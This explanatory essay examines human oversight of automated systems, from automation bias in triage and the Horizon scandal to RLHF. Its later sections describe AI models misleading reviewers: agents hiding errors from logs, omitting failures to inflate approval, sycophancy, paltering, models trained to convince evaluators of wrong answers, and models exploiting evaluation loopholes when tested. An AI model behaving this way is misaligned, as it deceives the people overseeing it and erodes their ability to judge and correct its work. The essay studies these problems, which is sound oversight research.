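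### Words, numbers and missing facts

In both papers, the AI's account was only a word or two long. Real systems often give longer accounts, and for several reasons these might be harder to resist when they are wrong.

One is fluent wording. Suppose the nurse's screen reads: "Low risk. Vital signs near normal, no cardiac history, pain consistent with indigestion." Every part of this may be true. Her own evidence is that the man looks terrible, which may be worth more, but she would struggle to turn it into an equally tidy sentence or to defend it to a colleague who hasn't seen him. Fluency is also a misleading cue here. A colleague who knows little about a case will often hesitate, and the hesitation prompts questions, whereas a language model can write just as smoothly from three facts as from thirty. This is an argument and not an experimental result. Qazi and colleagues' trial didn't vary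 how well the flawed advice read, so it can't show how much the fluency added. (Some systems may also learn to sound convincing because their training rewards it, which is a separate problem.)

Precise numbers raise a different difficulty, because a number can be correct and still be the wrong one to use. To take invented figures, suppose the screen gives the man a 2.3% chance of needing critical care, and that this is accurate for men with his age, complaint and vital signs, so that 23 out of 1,000 such men will need it. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 are grey and sweating, and that these include 15 of the 23. The chance is then 30% (15 in 50) for a man who is grey and sweating, and 0.8% (8 in 950) for the others. The software can't distinguish the two groups because its form has no field for sweating. The nurse can, so she has good reason to depart from the 2.3%. But "2.3%" looks like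 a measurement of this particular man, and "he looks bad" sounds like a vague impression that the measurement already includes. The decimal place reflects how finely the software calculates, not how much information it has about him.

A summary can leave out evidence against the system's conclusion, so the person reading it never sees that evidence. The telephone nurse's summary, for example, left out the near-faint. She may feel that she has checked the "low risk" label, because she read the whole summary and everything in it supported that label.

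Police forces in England and Wales may soon depend on summaries of this kind. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* sets out plans for officers to use AI to review and summarise evidence for disclosure, the process by which the prosecution gives the defence material that might help it. An average fraud case now contains over 4 million documents. The government will pilot tools that summarise digital material automatically, and aims to use them in all forces in 2027. An officer who reads that a suspect's messages contain nothing relevant will probably not look for the one that supports the suspect's alibi. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns of a culture in which people treat flawed automated outputs as "neutral and unchallengeable". Officers currently write these summaries by hand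 and can also miss messages, and neither article has evidence that the tools leave out more.

### Is the image on the screen a picture of anything?

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, make a more radical argument, drawn from legal and media theory. A photograph of a crowd refers to people who stood in a street, whereas a computer-vision system scanning the same crowd for threats works with strings of values that refer to statistical patterns and that only other machines can read. Santuber and colleagues call these *operational images*, a term from writers on media and art including Harun Farocki and Trevor Paglen. The boxes and labels on an operator's screen are a version made for human eyes. On this view, they seem to give the operator what she needs but have little connection to what the people in the street are living through. Human oversight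 as described in the AI Act therefore requires a person to monitor something she can't see.

Santuber and colleagues also argue that law works because people can contest its findings, since words like "reasonable" leave room for argument. A system's output carries the authority of mathematics and seems to leave only its accuracy open to question. But the nurse might accept that the man is "low risk" as the software defines risk and still object that the definition leaves out what matters about him.

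They also built an installation and showed it in Linz in 2025. It had 34 glowing red buttons and 33 screens of police and military footage, which computer-vision programs processed as visitors watched. The buttons triggered different commands at random, there was no manual, and the screens never showed the whole picture. Visitors must have felt vividly helpless, but the installation isn't evidence about real control rooms, because the artists designed it to be impossible to control.

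People can oversee such systems in at least some cases, though Santuber and colleagues say they argued in earlier work that this is impossible. A thermometer reading doesn't depict a fever, but a nurse can still check it by feeling the patient's forehead. She doesn't need to see what the software computes if she can also observe the patient without it. The article itself mentions research in which people identified automated systems' mistakes.

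The argument is much stronger for someone who has only the screen. A box marked "weapon" around a man's hand looks like part of the footage, but it is the program's guess drawn on top. An operator who keeps this in mind can at least ask to see the footage without the box. Schlicker and colleagues' last block included an even simpler case of an image that didn't show the real situation. The display beside each heart sound came from a different recording, and participants still didn't reliably override the AI.

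### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the cases so far, a single doctor or nurse gave way to the machine. In the Horizon scandal, investigators, prosecutors and courts believed an accounting system, which did not use AI, over the people who used it. Fujitsu supplied Horizon to Britain's Post Office, which introduced it in 1999, and its faults made money appear to be missing from branches run by sub-postmasters. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The government had paid about £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* by the Department for Business, Innovation,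 Science and Trade.

Horizon's balance was meant to represent the money in the branch. The sub-postmasters had independent evidence, because they knew what they had and hadn't taken, but courts heard it only as the word of the accused.

Some of this was probably automation bias on a national scale, but the Post Office also had motives that no physician in an experiment has. It spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The technology news site DIGIT reports the government's view that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. An organisation that withholds evidence against its computer system can't claim that the system fooled it. The courts are a better example of automation bias because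 they had no stake in Horizon, but they could weigh only the evidence that reached them.

Those courts started from a presumption in English law that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on changing the rule, gives its history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it without proof that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. It also needed proof that the computer had been working properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the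 section in 1999. The presumption has applied since 2000.

A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the side relying on the software must then prove that it was. The defendant's burden is low in principle, but a sub-postmaster knew only that her own figures didn't add up, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of faults at other branches. The government's and the critics' explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Proper disclosure would have given defendants evidence to rebut the presumption, and without it they had to prove a fault that they had no means of finding.

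The presumption also rests on a fact that is less relevant than it seems. Computers do usually work properly. But imagine 10,000 branches in a month when dishonest staff cause a real shortfall at ten of them and software faults create a false one at another ten. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, and half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Nobody investigates the branches where the accounts balance, so a court sees only cases from the group in which errors are common. (Again the figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever both theft and faults are rare.)

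Convictions could then make Horizon look more reliable, because each one appeared to confirm that a reported shortfall was a real theft, even though the court had relied on Horizon's figures to convict. Something similar happened in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, where physicians acted on a label and got results that seemed to support it. In both situations, someone had to compare cases that the people involved saw only one at a time. Computer Weekly did this in 2009, when it published the stories of seven sub-postmasters with similar problems. Seen together, the unexplained shortfalls began to look like a software fault rather than separate thefts.

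In its call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, the Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and to exclude evidence that a device captures, such as text messages and photographs. That is roughly the distinction between a representation and a record, although the ministry classed breathalyser readouts as captured evidence. A breathalyser estimates alcohol levels from a breath sample, which looks more like generating evidence. The ministry may have had practical reasons, since it also stressed the need to keep high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences running.

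In February 2026, the law reform charity JUSTICE backed an amendment that would require computer evidence to pass tests before a court could admit it (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). When the House of Lords debated the bill that month, one speaker pointed out that a lone defendant can hardly detect hidden flaws in a corporation's system (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

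The proposal came back on 10 March as Amendment 21. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it the same day after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, had the impression from a meeting that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He also read out the minister's account of stricter rules in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols. He remarked that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt.

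New rules could make it easier to challenge computer evidence, for instance by requiring the prosecution to hand over fault logs early. But they might not change the presumption that the computer was working, and a complaint in the same debate was that the government's approach left it in place. When Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, a defendant in England and Wales still had to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer was working.

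## Systems trained to win human approval

Horizon's accounts were wrong because the software had faults, and nobody had built it to be persuasive. Developers, however, train many language models partly on whether people like their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This can favour misleading answers even if nobody involved wants them. If raters can't tell a false answer from a true one, the false answer gets as much reward, or more if they like it better.

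A triage tool trained only on what later happened to patients isn't rewarded for convincing a nurse. But suppose the company behind the telephone service asks its nurses to rate each summary, and uses the ratings to train the program that writes the summaries. A nurse may well give a high rating to a tidy summary that supports the "low risk" label. She won't mark it down for leaving out the near-faint, because she never heard about it.

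### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem. Its example is a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. A planning program then looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. But some actions would make the cameras show a happy scene whatever was really happening.

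Their best-known example is a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanisms, using plans too complicated for a person to follow. *Core assumptions of ELK* quotes a passage in which people can't really know whether the diamond is safe or only appears to be. The vault's plan may have swapped it for a fake or interfered with the camera. The model that predicts the sensor readings may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it needs an accurate picture of the vault to predict them well. This is its *latent knowledge*, information that the model uses but doesn't output.

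Training the model to answer questions about the vault, using cases where people know the answer, would not reliably fix this, because two different ways of answering would do equally well in those cases. A *direct translator* answers from the model's own information about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person looking at the camera would conclude and gives that as the answer. Both answer correctly when the camera accurately shows whether the diamond is there. They differ only when the camera is misleading, and people can't supply the right answers for training in those cases.

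Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why careful labelling doesn't solve this. If the camera sometimes fools the people who write the training answers, the human simulator will match their answers more often than the direct translator will, so training will favour it. If these people never make a mistake, both will match the answers equally well, and which one emerges will depend on details that nobody chose.

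It is hard to say how often training would produce a human simulator. A simulator needs a good model of how people reason, which could be harder to learn than answering from the facts. But answering from the facts could also be hard, because the model's internal information about the vault may not come in units that correspond to "the diamond" or "the room". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The centre aims to solve alignment in the worst case, so its argument shows that ordinary training could go wrong in this way, but not whether it usually does.

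### Scoring what the reviewer believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize a closely related worry in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the system can respond to the full situation while the reviewer sees only part of it, such as a log file. Earlier analyses of RLHF assumed that people see everything the system does. From what she sees, the reviewer assigns a probability to each possible course of events. When she compares two pieces of work, she tends to choose the one with the higher expected value under those probabilities, and she does so more reliably when the difference is larger.

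A standard training algorithm takes her choices at face value. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns to maximise *judged value*, which is how good events look to her on average, and not *true value*, which is how good they are. For any course of events, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which judged value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over everything the system does, these quantities have to satisfy a simple equation:

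judged value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Now compare the system that looks best to the reviewer with the system that is really best, and suppose that they differ on both counts, so that the first has a higher judged value and a lower true value. The equation then leaves only two possibilities. Either the reviewer overestimates the first system more, or she underestimates it less (or both). Lang and colleagues give each a name:

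- A system shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another, if its average overestimation error is higher and its judged value is also higher.
- A system shows *overjustification*, relative to another, if its average underestimation error is lower and its true value is also lower.

They prove that at least one of these must occur in the situation just described if the same state of affairs always looks the same to the reviewer. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. The definitions also don't address whether the system would let a person correct it, which is the subject of a different model called the off-switch game.

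An example with invented figures shows how inflation works. A software agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, and each task is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent reports every failure, reviewers give it an average score of 0.6, which is correct. Now suppose it leaves failures out, so that its reports read the same whether or not the task succeeded. The reviewers know that some failures go unreported and assume that 80% of the tasks succeeded, so they score every task at 0.8.

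| Agent | True value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time, reports failures | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time, omits failures | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time, omits failures | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In the second row, reviewers overestimate each of the 40% of tasks that failed by 0.8 and underestimate each of the 60% that succeeded by 0.2. The third row works the same way. Both agents that omit failures show deceptive inflation relative to the honest agent, and the one in the third row scores higher than the honest agent despite doing worse work. Approval also doesn't distinguish the agent in the second row from the one in the third. When the reports no longer depend on how the task went, neither does the score, so training on the score no longer rewards success.

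The reviewers in this example allow for one hidden failure in every five tasks, so they aren't especially gullible. Their mistake is to apply the same assumption to every agent. If they assumed that fewer than 60% of these tasks had succeeded, the honest agent would win.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the reviewer isn't suspicious enough of a log with no messages, training favours an agent that hides its errors. In a small simulation, the trained agent stopped hiding them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

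But suspicion can also lead an agent to achieve less. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it writes brief reports, but wary reviewers score any task with a brief report at 0.5. If it spends more effort on documentation, it succeeds only 60% of the time, but reviewers can see when it succeeds and score it at 0.6 on average. The agent now wins more approval by achieving less, which is called overjustification. Underestimation falls from 0.35 to 0, and true value falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser entirely on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

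A hospital might reasonably prefer the 60% agent anyway, because thorough reports let someone catch and fix the failures. In the model, that benefit counts only if the true value includes it.

The model also leaves out an important possibility, that the system's actions directly affect what the reviewer sees. In the model, those actions affect what the reviewer sees only by changing the state of the world. A log file fits this assumption because it is part of the world, but a report that the system writes fits only if it is counted as part of the world too, as in the example above. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, but set such cases aside. A person who approves an agent's actions based on the agent's own description of them is in much the same position as that owner. Systems that write their own accounts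 therefore seem likely to have more room for inflation than the model allows.

The gap between judged and true value would close if reviewers knew exactly how the agent behaves. They would then score the third agent in the table at 0.5, whatever its reports left out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but testing an agent thoroughly before use can approximate it. Such testing may be getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Reviewers who rely on an agent's success rate in tests may then misjudge how often it succeeds in everyday work.

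Another option is to give the training algorithm information about what the reviewer could see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed, and in three of them the agent learned the truly best behaviour. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine what the person wanted. The method also needs a full description of what the reviewer would believe after every possible observation. Nobody could write that description for a triage nurse, though it is feasible for a simulated reviewer with two packages to install.

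### What happened when researchers trained models this way

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, is a mild and already familiar form of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

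Other side effects are harder to notice than flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's test sets, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering is the closest to the telephone nurse's summary, which was accurate in every sentence but left out the fact that mattered.

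In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether such training makes people worse judges, though its findings now need a substantial qualification. They trained models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

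The researchers then asked people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one specific to the task and one based on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they used an automatic test that imitated how the students checked code.

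| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so lack of effort doesn't explain these results. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

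Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reviewed the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the passages very short. In 86% to 88% of examples, the model being trained didn't have enough text to work out the correct answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In their reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

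Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for one of the three conditions, the questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost some of their text, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

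Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories also cut texts short, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The second point is reasonable as a point about oversight, since Lang and colleagues' model describes a judge who can't see the source. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and a competent developer wouldn't deliberately train a model to answer questions about a text it mostly can't read.

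The missing text also makes the experiment different from the vault example. In the vault, the model has the information that the diamond is gone and its answer conceals this. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model usually had nothing to conceal, because it didn't have the answer and learned to argue well for a guess. The evaluators did accept more of its wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training on approval can make falsehoods more convincing to people who are trying hard to catch them. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when developers give the model and the reward model the information they need. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

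### How persuasive are current models?

The models in that experiment were small and are now old. A recent comparison with human experts better indicates what an overseer might face today, though it concerns opinions rather than errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

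Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. In a later experiment on real donations to a charity, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

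Some of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points. In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

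Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information faster. That is plausible but not certain, because the restriction changed length and speed together. The coached debaters also made 54% more checkable claims per conversation without becoming significantly more persuasive, although that was only 1.6 extra claims.

These results don't measure how often an AI could talk a nurse out of a correct judgement, because a policy proposal has no correct answer, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the people it persuaded had no duty to check anything. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

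The finding about length suggests that a reviewer who faces a long, fast and well-argued account may do better with less of it at a time. But a shorter account also leaves out more facts that she might need.

### Judges who already know the machine's answer

A reviewer usually knows the system's conclusion before she starts checking, and this can affect how she reads everything else. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this tendency in people who judged a language model's answers knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

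In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer and a probability, questioned an early ChatGPT model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

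Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%. But the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model had got the question wrong, which implies that they were right about 82% of the time in the others. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the questioning had some use. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time.

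Participants in the second study read long answers from a newer model, GPT-4, and could research them online. After researching the answers, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This suggests that telling reviewers to look things up may not be enough. A person who searches for support for a claim will often find some. For example, a nurse who asks the sweating man only whether he has eaten something unusual may get an answer that fits indigestion.

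Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The reanalysis suggests that much of the benefit came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, and on factual questions this will become less common as models improve.

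### Can a second argument help?

The main reason for optimism is that a judge doesn't have to rely on one account. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides between them. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an equally capable opponent looks for its weaknesses. In *critique*, a model points out possible errors in an answer and the judge assesses them.

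Debate has one clear attraction in light of Hackenburg and colleagues' results. If an AI persuades people by producing more information than they can, a person has little chance of matching it, but another AI can. The advantage in speed and volume then cancels out, and the quality of the arguments should matter more. (Whether it matters *enough* depends on the judge, who still has to follow the exchange.)

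*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed with the consultant more often when it was a stronger model, and so became less accurate. The paper's title suggests that greater persuasiveness instead made judges more accurate in debate, where they heard both sides.

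The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of debate, because a consultant that is wrong half the time is much less accurate than most systems in use. A reviewer who accepts every answer has a baseline accuracy of 50% with this consultant, but 95% with a system that is right 95% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues' first study tested a simpler version under more realistic odds. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer in general. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other group and 75% for the model, but the study found no significant overall benefit from reading both sets of arguments. Their probability estimates were somewhat worse on a standard measure of accuracy.

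This pattern makes sense if arguments for both sides mainly make people more doubtful. Doubt helps people reject the model's wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject some correct ones. With a model that is right three times in four, the two effects roughly balance. With one that is right 95% of the time, the same amount of doubt would probably lower overall accuracy, though a hospital might still accept that to miss fewer emergencies. The result for wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis with an old model, so it needs repeating before anyone bases a procedure on it.

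There is less evidence about critique. Wen and colleagues list several studies of how models can assist human judges, including through critique and debate, but note that most didn't test these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They name a 2022 study of critique by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. Training on approval would tend to leave subtle errors behind, since raters catch the obvious ones. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were also poor at spotting missing facts.

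An opponent in a debate may be better than a checker at catching missing facts, because its task is to find whatever supports the other side. Suppose the telephone service had a second model read the full chat and argue that the man is not low risk. It would have good reason to mention the near-faint, and the nurse could then ask him about it. But however many models argue over the same chat, she won't learn that he is grey and sweating unless someone looks at him, because the chat doesn't contain that information.

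## When it is reasonable to follow the machine

People can do harm by overruling a machine that is right, although experiments on automation bias mostly count the harm they do by following one that is wrong. In 2015, someone overruled a computerised safety system on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses this example partly because hardly anyone has documented similar cases with medical AI.

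The general case against overriding goes like this:

1. The system is more accurate than the person reviewing it.
2. When two judges disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right.
3. So a reviewer who overrides the system lowers accuracy.
4. So she should defer to it.

Some philosophers have argued that it can be reasonable to defer to a machine. Bjerring and Busch, quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, hold that a doctor who meets her obligations as a knower will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that are about equally confident in different diagnoses. They think deferring to the algorithm looks reasonable because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

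### What a disagreement tells the nurse

The second premise is harder to dispute than it looks. The share of cases where only the system is right, minus the share where only the nurse is right, equals the difference between their overall accuracies. The more accurate of the two must therefore be right in more of their disagreements than the other, however their errors are related.

To see how many more, suppose that half of the nurse's patients are high-risk, the software sorts 95% of patients correctly, and she sorts 85% correctly. Both do equally well on high-risk and low-risk patients, and their errors are independent. (All of these figures are invented.) For 10,000 patients, that gives:

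| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Software wrong | 425 | 75 |

The nurse and the software disagree about 1,850 patients, and the software is wrong about 425 of them, or 23%. So when the screen shows "low risk" and the nurse thinks the man is seriously ill, there is a 23% chance that she is right.

It doesn't follow that she should send him to the waiting room. If she overrules the label, she avoids a missed emergency 23% of the time and raises a false alarm 77% of the time. That is worth doing if a missed emergency is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm (1,425 divided by 425), and in triage it could easily be worse than that. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3 when some errors are worse than others, because she can be right to overrule the software even if doing so usually raises a false alarm.

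This result depends heavily on the assumption that half the patients are high-risk. If only 10% are, her chance of being right when she wants to overrule "low risk" drops to about 3%, and a missed emergency has to be 30 times as bad as a false alarm to justify overruling it. A missed heart attack might still be that much worse than an unnecessary hour in a bed, but this is much less obvious.

Now suppose that half the patients are high-risk again, but an update has damaged the software and it sorts only 60% of patients correctly. It is wrong in 79% of its disagreements with the nurse. The nurse should overrule a "low risk" rating unless a false alarm does nearly four times as much harm as a missed emergency, which is hard to imagine.

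The right policy therefore depends on whether the software is working normally, which the nurse can't tell from the label. Schlicker and colleagues' participants were slow to notice when their system got worse. One clue is how often she and the software disagree, which would rise from 18.5% of patients to 43% if the software stopped working normally. Real rates can be much lower than either figure. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* reports an average of 6.5% for a chest X-ray aid in clinical use. A low rate could mean that the radiologists and the aid are both accurate, that they make the same mistakes, or that the radiologists tend to go along with the aid.

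### Accurate on average, or accurate about him?

Suppose that 2% of emergency patients are grey and sweating, and the software does no better than a coin toss on them because its form has no field for either sign. If it is right about 96% of the others, it is still right about 95% of patients overall. But a nurse who is right about 85% of the grey and sweating patients will be right in 85% of her disagreements with the software about them. The software's overall accuracy therefore doesn't apply when she is assessing one of these patients.

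This kind of gap is common in medical AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a systematic review in which most radiology models lost at least some accuracy on outside data. It also describes programs trained on X-rays from patients of all ages that failed on children's wrists, where the bones are still growing. The paper argues that statistics about a population can't give the categorical certainty that a decision about one patient demands. That is true, but the nurse's own judgement can't give it either. The useful part of the argument is that the accuracy figure may not apply to an unusual patient.

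Defenders of deference can reply that almost every reviewer who disagrees with a system thinks she has found an exception. Some of the best evidence on whether she has comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overruled its recommendations.

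A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, they estimated it from the records of other judges, relying on the court's almost random assignment of cases.

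The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin, but the other 10% beat the algorithm. Both groups used the information that the algorithm had in similar ways, so they seem to have differed in how they used the information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

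Private information can justify an override, but having it isn't enough. The two groups of judges had similar years of experience, so a nurse can't assume that twenty years at the desk put her in the top 10%. But sweating is a direct sign of illness, and a judge rarely has anything as informative about a defendant's future. Iversen and colleagues found that a quick look predicted deaths better than the triage tool did, which suggests that nurses may do better than judges when they override.

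### Could the hospital settle this in advance?

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that people should not rely on last-minute overrides, even in war. His example is a white van in a combat zone, which may be carrying explosives or a family. Soldiers would look at its movements, timing and proximity to known threats. Santoro says that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model.

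This is a good argument for adding a field for sweating to the triage form, but not for ignoring the man's sweat until someone adds it. Santoro rejects overrides only when the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. The telephone nurse is close to that position, but the nurse at the desk is not.

Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too novel for any model. If a model trained on extensive data can't cope with a new situation, he asks, why expect a tired person to do better? But the person can be useful without identifying the van correctly. She may only need to recognise that it is unlike anything the model was built for, and then wait or ask for another look. People may not be able to do this reliably under fire.

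His strongest point is that commanders and designers should decide beforehand how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed threat, so that the decision doesn't vary with each operator's nerves. A hospital could do the same. If it judges that a missed emergency is as bad as 20 false alarms, it can set the software to show "low risk" only when the chance of an emergency is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. A nurse who then overrules the label just because missed emergencies are terrible counts that harm twice. To justify overruling it, she needs evidence that the software didn't have. But if nobody has told her how the hospital set the threshold, she can't know whether the label already accounts for the harm of a missed emergency.

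Under Santoro's proposal, people would still watch for signs that the whole system is failing. This is sensible, but it would probably need to be someone's main job.

### When both are wrong

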